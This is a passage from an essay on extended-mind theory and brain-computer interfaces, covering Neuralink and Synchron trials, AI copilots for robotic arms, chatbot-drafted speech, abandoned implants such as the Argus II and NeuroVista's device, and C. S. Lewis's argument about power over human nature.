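Robert Rupert, another philosopher, compared notebooks with what psychologists know about memory. People who have learned a list of married couples, in which John's wife is Sally, are slower to learn a second list in which everyone has remarried and John's wife is Mary, because the old pairs get in the way. Someone who writes down both lists has no such trouble. People also remember a pair of words better if they make up their own sentence to link them, but doing this doesn't make a notebook entry easier to find. Rupert concludes that memories and notebooks are different kinds of thing. In his view, it is simpler to say that Otto's mind uses a notebook than that it includes one.

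This shows that notebooks differ from human memory in detail, but it's less clear that they need to match it to count as memory. A woman who could learn the second list as fast as the first would still have a memory, though an unusual one.

Rupert's other argument is more damaging. Without the fourth condition, anyone who can ring directory enquiries and trusts the operator already believes every number in the directory, which is absurd. With it, nothing becomes part of the mind until the conscious person inside the head has approved it, and the notebook starts to look like a tool again. An AI assistant is very like that operator but covers far more than telephone numbers, so the theory has most trouble with the kind of machine that people are now most likely to rely on.

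Much of the question of control stays the same whether or not Otto's notebook is part of his mind. If a thief takes the notebook, Rupert can agree that Otto is about as badly off as if he had lost those memories. Rupert and Clark and Chalmers disagree about what the thief has done. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person, and a court that accepted this would treat the theft as closer to assault.

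### Trusting a machine that has an owner

Clark and Chalmers leave open whether Otto would believe something that another person had slipped into his notebook. They don't think the risk of tampering counts against the notebook, since a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain. That was a fair comparison in 1998, when anyone who wanted to alter Otto's notebook had to get hold of it first. But the company behind an AI assistant can alter it for every customer at once. It may also earn money from what those customers go on to buy, whereas the seller of a paper notebook has no stake in where Otto goes after the sale.

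People are not good at noticing such changes. A New Scientist feature on handing memory over to devices mentions an experiment in which researchers secretly added a word to a list that people had typed. The participants rarely noticed.

A user who trusts a machine as automatically as she trusts her memory gives up her best chance of noticing when its mistakes serve the seller's interests. Memory also misleads people, and nobody could get through a day while doubting all of it, but its mistakes don't usually favor a seller.

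Clark returned to the subject in a 2025 article, *Extending Minds with Generative AI*. He still holds that people are by nature builders of hybrid thinking systems, and he is hopeful about those that include generative AI. Part of his evidence is that Go players began to try more new moves after programs surpassed them, and weren't merely copying the programs. But he says users need to learn when to rely on what an AI system offers and when to question it.

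That is sensible advice, but it fits badly with the condition of automatic trust. By the 1998 conditions, an assistant that its user keeps questioning is not part of her mind. Clark could answer that people also question their memories, as when someone goes back to check that he locked the door, and that with practice they might doubt a machine just as readily. This is easy to believe of a map or a notebook, but less so of a machine whose answers go far beyond what its user knows, because she may know nothing that would prompt doubt when she needs it.

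### Whether people were always hybrids

The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles thinks people have already merged with computers. Gardels (2026), in *We Are Already Post-Human*, reports her view that the two form joint systems with "distributed cognition and distributed decision-making". If all the computers failed, rich societies couldn't move food or fly aeroplanes. Hayles also thinks the self-contained individual with a rational free will never existed, since people depended on their gut bacteria long before they depended on computers. In *The end of being human*, she argues that the separation between human and artificial is an illusion. Gardels adds that such a merger blurs "the line of who or what is in control."

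She is more careful in Damiani's interview *When We Became Posthuman* (2025), where she doubts that people have free will inside such systems but insists that they sometimes act as individuals. Her example is Anna Karenina, whose decision to throw herself in front of a train must have been her own because it was very bad for all the organisms living in her.

Even if people have always been hybrids, a further merger with machines could still be dangerous. The long history of hybrids shows that people can survive joining themselves to other things, but not that every partner is a good one. Tapeworms, for example, have lived in people for a long time and harm them. Hayles told Damiani that the newest combinations of life and technology bring "existential risks" along with their opportunities.

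The older partners also differed from the new ones in ways that affect control. Gut bacteria die with their host, so they have a rough stake in its survival, whereas a company can profit from a customer's bad decisions. Hayles draws on the philosopher Bernard Stiegler's idea that taming fire changed the human jaw and tongue and so helped bring about language. Fire changed people deeply, but nobody owned it or could adjust everyone's fires from a distance.

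The futurist Max More took a more hopeful view in the 1990s. In *Beyond the Machine*, he points out that people already consist of tiny biochemical machines, such as neurons, so adding a few artificial ones needn't make anybody less free and might make them freer. The brain has many connections running from its emotional centres to the cortex and few running back, which he thinks is why people find it so hard to stop being angry. Adding artificial connections from the cortex to the emotional centres would give people more control over themselves. But More also warns that people could use similar techniques to make "happy slaves", so even he doesn't think merging with machines is safe just because people are already made of them.

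Urban asked whether a thinking machine would be content to serve as an extension of a person, but people can also serve as extensions of a machine. Clark holds that the living organism, and the brain within it, remains the core of any extended mind. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* challenges this with the idea of "human-extended machine cognition", in which the machine is at the centre and people are the extension. A small example is a website that makes visitors pick out the traffic lights in photographs and uses their answers to train a program. The task takes each visitor only a few seconds.

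### Keeping the machine outside

The philosopher Nicholas Agar would rather keep powerful technology out of the body. Apart from his worries about how radical enhancement would affect human values, he argues in *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) that an external tool can often deliver the same useful results without changing its user. Someone who needs to move a piano to the fourth floor can hire a crane instead of getting stronger arms. The crane can also be far more powerful than any arm because it doesn't have to be attached to a body.

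The same reasoning applies to machines that help people think. A computer on a desk doesn't have to work with living tissue, and its owner can replace it or put it away without an operation. She can also work out her own answer before she looks at the machine's, so she can still check one against the other. For most of what healthy people want from AI, the case for keeping the machine outside the body seems strong. Anyone proposing an implant should have to say what it would do that a screen and headphones couldn't.

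Joining a machine to the brain sometimes offers something a separate machine can't. Speed may matter if a pilot has to react to a warning faster than she could read or hear it, though eyes and ears are quick and such cases are probably rare. If Musk is right that a joined AI would feel like oneself, it would offer something no desktop computer does. Some people also want to change themselves, not just get something done. A mathematician who gets a correct proof from an AI system still has to work to understand it, if that is what she wanted. An external tutor could help her, but only as far as her brain can follow.

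Agar also claims a little too much for his advice. The drivers in Montreal and the doctors in Poland had no implants, yet their skills may still have changed. If Clark and Chalmers are right, a machine on a desk can become part of its user once she relies on it constantly and stops questioning it. Whether it changes her depends more on how she uses it than on where it is.

The advice is least useful to people who can't operate an external tool. Someone who can neither move nor speak can't use a keyboard or give a spoken command, and most people who have had electrodes implanted in their brains to operate a computer are paralysed.

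## Acting through a brain implant: what users and trials show

Noland Arbaugh lost the use of his arms and legs in an accident at a lake in 2016. For the next eight years he used a computer by tapping its screen with a stick held in his mouth. On 28 January 2024 he became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. In *The Merge*, Vance describes how a surgeon removed a circle of Arbaugh's skull and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Arbaugh can now move a cursor by thinking about where it should go. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page quotes him as saying that he has found work through the implant.

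Arbaugh liked the idea of becoming a cyborg. So far the implant lets him do roughly what most people do with a computer mouse.

### What implants could do at the end of 2026

By November 2026 Neuralink had worked with more than 30 participants. On 25 November it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would let it start a pivotal trial, which a company must complete before it can ask to sell a device. People with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, may be eligible. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the company did not say how many people would take part or for how long, and that the implant remains experimental. A few days later, a critic who writes as The Drey Dossier complained that Neuralink still hadn't produced a promised peer-reviewed paper on its human results. If so,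 most of what outsiders know about its users comes from the company and the users.

Neuralink's rival Synchron avoids opening the skull. Doctors pass a mesh tube studded with electrodes through the jugular vein into a blood vessel near the motor cortex. Huxiu's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026) reports ten people with the first version, one of whom has used it for more than five years. Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026) reported in June that the company was preparing its own pivotal trial. On 12 November, Synchron paused enrolment in a trial of the second version because of a problem with the lead that joins the electrodes to the electronics inside the body. It said that it had found no safety hazard and that the FDA had not asked for the pause.

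University groups have been testing implants for longer. *Performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in people with implanted brain–computer interfaces* (Hahn et al., 2026) reports on 14 people with Utah arrays, small grids of electrodes that surgeons push into the cortex. Most of the arrays kept picking up intended movements, for up to 7.3 years. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a man who had lost all four limbs received an implant in Shanghai in 2025 and used it to play chess and racing games. Merge Labs, which OpenAI's Sam Altman helped to found, wants to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes.

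These figures can't be reliably added together because the groups in published studies are small and sometimes overlap, as Tu (2026) notes in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*. Tu also warns against treating any type of implant as generally safe. The recorded harms Tu lists include the loss of functions that participants had come to depend on.

The most striking results are in speech. Casey Harrell, who has ALS and takes part in the BrainGate trial, can talk through an implant for twelve hours at a stretch, according to Space Daily's *A brain-computer interface has, for the first time, restored fluent everyday speech* (2026). Nicholas Card and colleagues reported in 2024 that the system got 97.5 per cent of his words right, from a vocabulary of 125,000, at about 32 words a minute. People usually talk at about 160 words a minute.

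*Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* (Zou, Gamez and colleagues, 2025) describes a person paralysed in all four limbs who used a brain implant to drive a real car remotely around a closed test site, moving a cursor to set its speed and direction. The researchers later added a mental "click" that stopped the car. Using the cursor and click together, the participant drove through a simulated town with traffic and performed as well as a comparison group without paralysis. The participant controlled the steering and brakes, and in that respect had more control than a passenger in a driverless taxi.

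All of these uses give people back something they had lost, so none of them is enhancement. *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement* (Gordon and Seth, 2024) still discusses implants that would improve a healthy mind as a prospect. At least one healthy person has had electrodes implanted in his brain without a medical reason. In 2014 the neurologist Phil Kennedy paid a surgeon in Belize to do this so that he could record his own speech signals. He temporarily lost the ability to speak after the operation and gained no new ability.

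### From intention to action

Suppose a woman who can't move her hand wants to put a cursor on the letter T. The machine influences the result at several points.

| Step | What happens | What the machine settles |
|---|---|---|
| Training, beforehand | She tries to move towards targets on a screen while software adjusts a program called a decoder | What her signals mean, assuming she was aiming at the target throughout |
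| Recording | She tries to move her hand, and electrodes pick up activity from nearby neurons | Nothing about her aim, but signals the electrodes miss are lost |
| Decoding | The decoder estimates the direction and speed she intends | The best guess at this movement |
| Smoothing | A filter blends that estimate with the cursor's recent motion | How much weight her latest signals get |
| Completion (some systems only) | More software picks the likeliest word or object | Which word or object |
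| Action | The cursor, voice or robotic arm produces the result | Details such as the grip or the tone of voice |

The quality of the recording limits how well a brain implant can work, because better software can't recover signals the electrodes didn't pick up. Huxiu describes a 2025 study of ten Synchron users in which signals were stronger when the electrodes covered more of the brain's main movement area.

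The Kalman filter is a common tool for smoothing cursor movement. In its simplest form, it sets the cursor's speed to p + K(m − p), where p is the speed predicted from the cursor's recent motion, m is the speed estimated from the user's latest brain signals, and K is a weight between 0 and 1. If p is 4 centimetres a second, m is 8 and K is 0.25, the cursor moves at 5 centimetres a second. A low K steadies a jittery cursor but also slows its response when the user changes her mind.

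None of that seems worrying, because an ordinary arm also depends on circuits in the spinal cord and the back of the brain that smooth its movements without conscious control. The woman can also see the cursor and push it back if it drifts.

Completion is different because the machine adds information that didn't come from the user. Speech systems usually choose the sentence with the highest value of P(signals | sentence) × P(sentence). The first term is how well the sentence fits the brain signals, and the second is how common such a sentence is in general. Say a man tries to tell his wife "I left it on the boat", and his signals fit "boat" twice as well as "coat". If the language model rates the sentence with "coat" as five times as likely, the system prints "coat" because that sentence's combined score is 2.5 times as high.

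The model would have to be right far more often than wrong for anyone to use it. But its mistakes tend towards what people usually say, so they most affect users who want to say something unusual. Those users can at least see the wrong word on the screen.

### An AI copilot for a robotic arm

Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, took completion further by adding software that infers what the user is trying to do. Participants wore a cap that reads electrical activity through the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG), which needs no surgery but gives weaker signals than an implant. According to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), three of the four participants had no impairment and the fourth was paralysed from the waist down. The researchers also tried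 the cap on two other paraplegic people but could not read their attempted leg movements well enough to continue, so the results come only from people for whom it worked.

In one task, participants had to move a cursor to one of eight targets and hold it there for half a second. The paralysed man hit targets at 3.9 times the rate with the copilot as without it, according to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *Brain-AI System Translates Thoughts Into Movement*.

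The other task used a robotic arm, four blocks and four crosses marked on a table. A camera and a vision program located the blocks and crosses. The participant steered the arm, which automatically picked up or put down a block once it came within 2.54 centimetres of an available block or cross. Neighbouring blocks were 12 to 14 centimetres apart, so the participant still had to do most of the steering.

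The paralysed man failed all 32 attempts to move a single block without the copilot, but succeeded in 10 of 32 with it. The other three participants succeeded in 25 of 80 attempts without it and 63 of 80 with it. With the copilot, the paralysed man also moved all four blocks in a set order in about six and a half minutes, which he couldn't do at all on his own. These are big gains, but he still failed about two-thirds of his single-block attempts, so the copilot is some way from being useful for kitchen tasks.

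It seems right to say that he moved the blocks, at least when things went well. He chose a block and brought the arm to it, and if he had wanted a different block, he would have got that one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call this kind of control "tracking".

During his first four attempts at the four-block task, the copilot used a different rule, which ranked the possible goals partly by the direction he was moving in. The arm once missed the correct block and took a wrong one about five seconds later, and twice it failed to put a block down on a cross he had reached. These mistakes came from the rule for guessing his goal, not from worse steering, so it would be unfair to say that he picked up the wrong block.

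The copilot also recognised only blocks and crosses. If he had wanted to put a block two centimetres to the left of a cross, the arm would have put it on the cross. He could control the arm, but only to pursue goals the engineers had set. This did not limit him in the laboratory, because he had agreed to put blocks on crosses. At home, someone might want to stand a cup on a letter to stop it blowing away, and a copilot designed to recognise cups and tables might keep moving the cup off the letter.

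The general idea predates the recent enthusiasm for AI. In *Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance*, Downey, Weiss and colleagues (2016) had already combined brain signals with a robotic arm that used computer vision to guide its reach. *A Conversational Brain-Artificial Intelligence Interface* by Meunier, Žák and colleagues (2024) proposes giving the machine much more control. The user supplies only a high-level intention, and an AI agent works out the details. It is meant to help people with cognitive impairments, who often can't use an ordinary BCI. That is a good reason, but the same people may find it hardest to tell whether the agent has understood them.

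### Replies drafted by a chatbot

Bradford Smith, the third person to receive a Neuralink implant, has ALS and can't speak. He types by moving a cursor, and in FOX 29's *3rd Neuralink brain implant patient able to communicate despite non-verbal ALS*, he said the hardest part is thinking faster than he can type. So he and the Neuralink team made an app that listens to a conversation and offers him replies written by Musk's chatbot, Grok. The app can speak them in a copy of his former voice. Synchron has built something similar with models from OpenAI.

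Smith also uses Grok to draft online posts. In *Nonverbal Neuralink Patient Is Using Brain Implant and Grok to Generate Replies*, Tangermann quotes him as saying, "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft."

That seems the right view of responsibility. A president who reads out a speechwriter's sentence has said it and can't later blame the speechwriter. People who sign a birthday card with a printed verse mean the good wishes, even if they would never have written the verse themselves. Smith can read each reply before he sends it, so he has more chance to check what the machine does for him than the user of a robotic arm that closes its grip by itself.

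It is less clear that he controls what he says as well as a person who can talk. Suppose a friend invites him to the lake, and the app offers "Sounds great", "Not today" and "Who else is going?" He wants to joke about what happened last time, but the conversation would move on in the minute it would take him to type the joke, so he picks "Sounds great". He means it and has chosen it over two alternatives, but his friend can't tell that he wanted to make a joke.

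He can still turn the app off and type everything himself, so the machine passes the withdrawal test in a sense, but he is then silent while he types. This problem should shrink as implants get faster, since a man who can produce his own sentence in three seconds has little reason to accept one the app suggests. Harrell's speech implant may therefore give its user more control than a better chatbot would. It also uses a language model, but to work out which words he is trying to say rather than to suggest what he might like to say.

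Because his words and the app's are spoken in the same copied voice, his friends can't hear which ones he wrote. They may not mind, but they may become more familiar with the app's jokes than with his own.

### Feeling in control

A person's sense of agency is the feeling of causing an action. People usually have this feeling when they actually cause the action, so they rarely need to distinguish the two, but the distinction matters with brain-computer interfaces.

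Users often come to feel that the machine's movements are their own. *Consent in flux* describes interviews by Kögel and colleagues with nine BCI users. One user, Nicole, said that on about her second day of training with a robotic arm "it became my arm", and she began to talk about what she had done instead of what the arm had done. When the machine made a mistake, users tended to blame themselves. "When there was a wrong command, I got cross with myself," said one, who assumed the cause was poor concentration.

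This self-blame could cause problems. A user who thinks she wasn't concentrating has no reason to report a faulty decoder. And if users feel responsible for the machine's errors, their sense of responsibility is a poor guide to which actions they controlled.

Psychologists have long known that such feelings can mislead. In the rubber hand illusion, an experimenter strokes a rubber hand in front of someone while stroking that person's own hidden hand in the same rhythm, and many people start to feel that the rubber hand is theirs. *Linking Embodiment, Simulator Sickness, and EEG Activity During XR–BCI Use* explains this sense of having and controlling a body as an inference the brain makes by comparing sensory input with what it expected.

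*Visual feedback dominates the sense of agency for brain-machine actions* (Nathan Evans and colleagues, 2015) tested the inference in people using a BCI. Participants moved a cursor with their brain signals, and the researchers sometimes altered the movement they saw. Participants generally felt less in control when the cursor departed from their decoded signals. But when those signals were sending the cursor the wrong way and the researchers corrected it, participants could feel more in control, and a larger correction could strengthen the feeling.

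In those trials, people got what they wanted and took that as a sign that they were causing it. A copilot also produces the result its user wants, as the researchers did, but its purpose is to help. The more errors it corrects without the user noticing, the more the user may feel in control.

Not every kind of help has this effect. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* (Zeng, Shen and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier studies in which control switched back and forth between the user and a robot. Users felt less agency and found the switching frustrating. This is probably because people notice and dislike a handover, but don't notice a small correction in the direction they were already going.

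Zeng and colleagues address this by continuously blending the user's commands with the copilot's. This probably makes the arm more pleasant to use, but it also removes the moment at which the user could tell that the machine had taken over. A design that improves the feeling of control can therefore make it harder for users to judge how much control they actually have. A light on the arm that came on whenever the copilot was contributing more than the user could restore some of that information, though users might well ask for it to be switched off.

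### What patients say about themselves

An implant can also change how people feel about their own lives. For *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017), Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six of the 15 people in the first trial of an implant that warned of epileptic seizures. Electrodes on the surface of the brain picked up patterns that tended to come before a seizure, and a handheld device warned the user, who could then take medicine or get somewhere safe. The implant recorded brain activity but never sent signals into the brain.

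Four of the six said they felt more confident or more in control. One of them could "push on" and do what he wanted, such as play cricket. A fifth took little notice of the warnings and "just kept on doing" their own thing.

The other two described much stronger effects, in opposite directions. Patient 6 had always hated her epilepsy. The device seemed alien at first, but after a while "it became me", and she said that with it she had found herself. She could bake and take a bath without fear, and felt that nothing could stop her. Before she got the device, Patient 3 had coped by more or less pretending she didn't have epilepsy. Her device was "always beeping and always red", and she felt she had no control over what she was going to do. She became depressed again.

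Both women had the same kind of device, which only gave them information. In principle, a wristband that predicted seizures equally well could have affected them in the same way. The interviews are therefore rather good evidence about how people are affected by repeatedly receiving important information about themselves from a machine, but weak evidence about the effects of joining a machine to a brain. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that doctors might be right not to offer such implants to patients who already struggle to fit their illness into their picture of themselves.

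Patient 6's case also shows two meanings of "control". She couldn't control the device, which gave its warnings whether she wanted them or not, but it gave her control over her day. Clynes and Kline promised their astronaut something similar, and in her case it seems to have worked. Gilbert and colleagues are warier. They suggest that her feeling that she could do anything may have distorted her sense of what she was capable of, and they point out that interviews can't establish whether such feelings are accurate. They also acknowledge that six volunteers can't show how common either reaction is.

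#### Deep brain stimulation

Deep brain stimulation (DBS) does send signals into the brain. Electrodes deep inside it deliver regular electrical pulses, most often to relieve the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease. Well over 100,000 people have had DBS, so it ought to provide much better evidence than BCIs do.

Some of those people say the implant changed them. Kamienski's *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface* mentions patients who felt "like a machine" or like an "electric doll". Such reports led many philosophers to treat it as established that deep brain stimulation (DBS) alters personality. Frederic Gilbert, who had led the epilepsy interviews, and two colleagues reviewed more than 1,500 articles for *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble* (2018). They found that the philosophical literature on the subject had grown fast but very little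 first-hand research supported it.

That doesn't show that personality stays the same, because few people had checked. Checking is hard because Parkinson's disease and the drugs for it both affect mood and drive, and doctors often reduce the drugs after the operation. Someone who becomes reckless in the year after the operation may be reacting to any of these, or to being able to walk again. Patients also differ before the operation. In a study of 17 people with DBS, Gilbert and other colleagues found that the more alienated patients had felt by their illness beforehand, the more estranged from themselves they felt afterwards.

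The sceptics seem to have the stronger case on how often these changes happen. The "electric doll" reports still deserve attention because they describe people who noticed a change and disliked it. Patients whose values shifted along with their mood might not report anything wrong, so interviews with patients alone could miss them. Asking their families before and after the operation might reveal such cases, though families have their own ideas about how a sick relative should behave.

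### From patients to healthy users

All of these people were trying to regain something or to manage a disease, and this affects how they judge their machines. Arbaugh compares his implant with a stick held in his mouth, while a healthy person would compare it with a hand. The three unimpaired people in the copilot experiment would have moved the blocks far faster by hand. Patients may tolerate mistakes by a decoder, or guesses by a chatbot, that other people would not. They may also be more careful, because a wrong word from a speech implant can lead a carer to do the wrong thing.

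The machines are also far less capable than the brains they are attached to. A cursor implant passes on a direction and a speed, and the user alone decides where to move the cursor and why. So even if all of today's users were perfectly satisfied, we could infer little about an implant that took part in their reasoning.

Kamienski discusses a device that would come closer to that. It would monitor a soldier's brain for signs of overload or anxiety and stimulate the brain to correct them, all without the soldier noticing. Parts of this already exist. The US Air Force has worked with Neurable on headphones that track attention, and Aptima is developing a helmet that monitors helicopter pilots. Neither stimulates the brain yet, but Kamienski predicts that the military will add this.

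Kamienski calls the danger "cognitive autocorrect". Autocorrect on a phone fixes typing errors but sometimes changes the meaning before the writer notices. Similarly, a device that adjusted a soldier's thinking might narrow the options that came to mind while the soldier still felt in control. He offers no experiment on such a device, but Evans and colleagues' cursor result makes the worry more plausible.

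Harrell's implant, like autocorrect, shows its words on a screen, so he can spot its mistakes. If it prints "coat", he knows that he was trying to say "boat". A soldier who feels calm has no such output to check, so he may not be able to tell whether the calm came from the device or from himself. He could test whether he can tell by having a technician switch the stimulation off on randomly chosen days, without saying which, and guessing each evening whether it had been on. If he guessed no better than chance, he would know not to rely on his own impression of when the device was influencing him.

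## Makers, owners and governments: who else can alter an upgrade

A technician who can switch off a soldier's implant for an experiment can also switch it off for other reasons. An implant that exchanges data with outside computers will rarely pass the test of ownership, because several parties may be able to alter it after surgery without asking its user.

### Who can reach an implant after surgery

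| Who | What they might read | What they might change or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Brain signals, and when the user is awake | Update the software, lock features, charge a subscription, end support |
| Cloud provider | Anything the maker stores without encryption | Cut off a maker that hasn't paid its bill |
| Insurer | Records of use | Refuse to pay for a battery or a repair |
| Employer | Attention and tiredness during shifts | Make the device a condition of the job |
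| Army | The same, around the clock | Change the settings by order |
| Court | Recordings that could serve as evidence | Order a maker to stop selling or supporting a feature |
| Intruder | Whatever the radio link carries | Change the settings or drain the battery |

Some of this has already happened with devices outside the brain. In 2017 an Ohio judge let prosecutors use data from a man's pacemaker against him in an arson case. Medicare, the American public insurer, keeps paying for a breathing machine for sleep apnoea only if early records show the patient uses it on most nights. In January 2024 Apple disabled the blood-oxygen feature in new watches sold in the United States after losing a patent dispute.

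Outside access can also protect the user. In 2017 the FDA announced a software update for about 465,000 Abbott pacemakers, because an intruder within radio range could have drained the battery or changed the heart's rhythm. If nobody could have altered the pacemakers, the flaw would have remained until they were removed. Patients had to visit a clinic for the update, so they could refuse it. An implant could likewise pass the test of ownership if its maker could change it only with the user's permission.

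### A bionic eye without a maker

The Argus II let people whose retinas had failed see patches of light and dark. A camera on the user's glasses sent pictures to a wearable processor, which passed them by radio to electrodes on the retina. The Californian company Second Sight supplied the device to more than 350 people. Stealth Optional's *Bionic Eye users left blind, looking for parts after company abandonment* puts the price as high as $150,000 an eye.

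Barbara Campbell had used her Argus II implant for four years when it beeped and shut down as she was changing trains in the New York subway. Science Friday quotes her account from a 2022 investigation by Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris for *IEEE Spectrum*. Argus II users later found that nobody would repair their implants. According to Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'*, Second Sight began phasing out the device in 2019 to concentrate on a brain implant, and then nearly collapsed. One user, Ross Doerr, told *IEEE Spectrum* that the company contacted none of its patients after its financial trouble in 2020, according to Patient Safety Learning.

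Another user got his sight back only because a former user gave him a spare processor. Boing Boing's *Bionic eye company going out of business, leaving patients "in the dark"* (2022) says that a dead implant left in place can cause medical complications and interfere with MRI scans, and that removing it could be painful or expensive.

In February 2022 Second Sight planned to merge with Nano Precision Medical, a biotechnology company, and Futurism found no plan to support the people who already had implants. The merger went through that August. The combined company, Vivani Medical, now works mainly on drug-releasing implants, and it put the brain implant into a subsidiary called Cortigent.

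The Argus II did better on the test of ownership after Second Sight abandoned it, because hardly anyone was left who could alter it. Its users were still worse off, because keeping other people out of a machine is not enough if the user also needs somebody able and willing to repair it. Sandberg's *Your eyes will be discontinued* compares the case to the "bricking" of smart household gadgets, which stop working when their makers stop supporting them. A household gadget, however, is easier to replace than an implant.

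### The implant Rita Leggett had to give up

Rita Leggett had epilepsy from the age of three. She couldn't go to the supermarket alone and barely left the house. According to the Star-Telegram, she was 49 when researchers recruited her in 2010 for the Australian trial of the seizure-warning implant. "We became one," she says in *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, and she seems to be the Patient 6 who told Gilbert and colleagues that the device became her.

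The maker, NeuroVista, spent $70 million and then couldn't find more investors. The trial team let Leggett keep the implant for as long as they could. But if its battery ran out or a lead broke, the company would no longer be there to help. Leggett and her husband offered to remortgage their house to buy the device, according to Frederic Gilbert. She was the last participant to have the implant taken out.

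*How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023), a case report that Gilbert co-wrote, draws on six years of interviews with her. It describes lasting trauma after the removal and argues that her rights may have been infringed, because she was "robbed of her de novo agential capacities", the new abilities to act that the implant had given her. She now takes medicine when she feels a seizure may be coming, and sometimes asks her husband whether she should. Mark Cook, the neurologist who led the trial, later co-founded Epiminder, which makes a recorder that sits under the scalp. The FDA authorised it in 2025 for long-term monitoring, not for warning people before a seizure.

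A surgeon can't normally operate on a competent adult who refuses. The patient was presumably compelled to have her implant removed because it would eventually have failed inside her with nobody to deal with it. Owning it outright would have given her a stronger claim to keep it and perhaps some more good years, but she would still have had no supply of parts.

*Non-voluntary BCI explantation* argues that it is defensible to see the implant either as literally part of her mind or as a support for abilities that lay in her brain. Even on the second view, which a BMJ blog calls the more cautious one, she depended heavily on it. *Consent in flux* holds that taking away a mere tool matters no more than replacing a faulty keyboard. That can't be right for tools in general, since Otto would be badly off without his notebook even if it were only a tool.

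*A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* asks whether manufacturers should keep intellectual property rights in a device that has become part of somebody's body. No one holds such rights over another person's natural organs. The paper proposes halting non-medical brain implants until researchers understand their effects on the mind. Research on removing neural devices has rarely focused on identity. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* reviewed about a hundred studies, and only seven made identity an integral part of the discussion.

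#### What a court would say

An American in Leggett's position would probably lose in court. *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Post-Trial Access* (Foulkes, Versalovic and colleagues, 2026) found that US courts have so far recognised no right to receive an experimental treatment, or to keep receiving one after a trial ends. The closest precedents concern drugs. In *Abney v. Amgen* (2006), people with Parkinson's disease sued to keep receiving an experimental drug after Amgen stopped the trial. The appeals court held that Amgen had promised them nothing, because it was not a party to the consent agreement and the researchers' assurances couldn't bind it. The judges also noted signs of brain damage in monkeys, mixed evidence that the drug worked, and the danger that companies would run fewer trials if courts made them continue treatment.

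Those are good reasons to let a company stop supplying a doubtful drug, but they carry less weight when an implant works and will stay in the patient's head. As Foulkes and colleagues point out, symptoms can come back worse than before the trial, and insurers often refuse to pay for maintenance because the device is experimental. One participant with an implant for depression said, "If this turns off, I get sick again."

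Researchers now plan more often for what happens after a trial ends. In an international survey of people running neural-implant trials, 88 per cent said they had given their ethics board such a plan, and 77 per cent had put one in the consent agreement. But a plan may give participants little help, because under many consent forms they must ask their own insurer to pay, and pay the bill themselves if it refuses.

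### Lewis's argument about power

Second Sight and NeuroVista harmed their users by running short of money. The writer and literary scholar C. S. Lewis worried about people with far more power than that. In *The Abolition of Man*, from lectures he gave in 1943, he argued that humanity's power to remake itself would end with a few people remaking everyone else. His argument runs roughly as follows:

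1. Every new power over nature belongs to particular people, who can use it on others or withhold it from them. It is "power exercised by some men over other men with Nature as its instrument".
2. A generation that can shape its descendants' minds leaves them weaker than itself. Eventually a small group, whom Lewis called the Conditioners, will settle what all later people are like.
3. Teachers used to pass on values that they themselves obeyed. Lewis called these inherited values the *Tao* and thought that civilisations largely shared them. The Conditioners choose which values to produce in others, so they stand outside the *Tao*.
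4. People who have stepped outside all inherited values have no reason to prefer one aim to another, so they follow whichever impulse is strongest.
5. Impulses come from nature, through things like heredity and digestion. So nature rules the Conditioners and, through them, everyone else.

Lewis had in mind eugenics and state education backed by a perfected psychology. Not all of his premises hold for upgrades that adults choose for themselves.

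Lewis's first argument holds up best. He remarked that a man who pays someone to carry him is not thereby strong. Similarly, an Argus II user who bought sight from Second Sight still depended on the company, which later stopped supporting the implant. But a buyer usually gains some power too. A ferry pilot can use a headset to see rocks, even if the company that sold it to her could switch it off.

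The second premise is about people who have no say because they haven't been born. It fits parents choosing upgrades for their children much better than adults choosing their own implants, because an adult already has values and can ask what the device is for. Adults' choices can also bind people who come later indirectly, as car owners' choices did when towns grew up around roads, but no group of Conditioners planned that.

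The third claim seems too strong even for Lewis's own cases. A mother who raises her daughter to be less obedient than she was is choosing which values to pass on, and she bases that choice on other values she holds, such as honesty. Lewis allowed that people could reform the *Tao* from within. Engineers who decide what an implant will encourage could be doing the same, or could be careless, without abandoning morality.

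Against the fourth claim, Second Sight's managers dropped the Argus II because they had run short of money, not on a whim. A company that controls people's upgrades is more likely to follow revenue than impulse, and a government can at least tax or fine a company that follows revenue. Lewis would say that anyone who offers moral reasons for a new aim is drawing on the *Tao* without acknowledging it. He may be right, but then the Conditioners could draw on it too.

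The last step of the argument depends on what counts as nature. If a Conditioner's digestion is part of nature, then so is the brain of a man who follows the *Tao*, and nature rules both men.

#### The liberal reply

Liberals answer more directly that people should choose for themselves and many firms should compete to supply them. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "genetic supermarket" where parents could order traits for their children. He thought its great virtue was that no central authority would decide what future humans were like. This argument is stronger when adults buy for themselves. If hundreds of firms sell memory implants and anyone can decline them, it is hard to identify the Conditioners.

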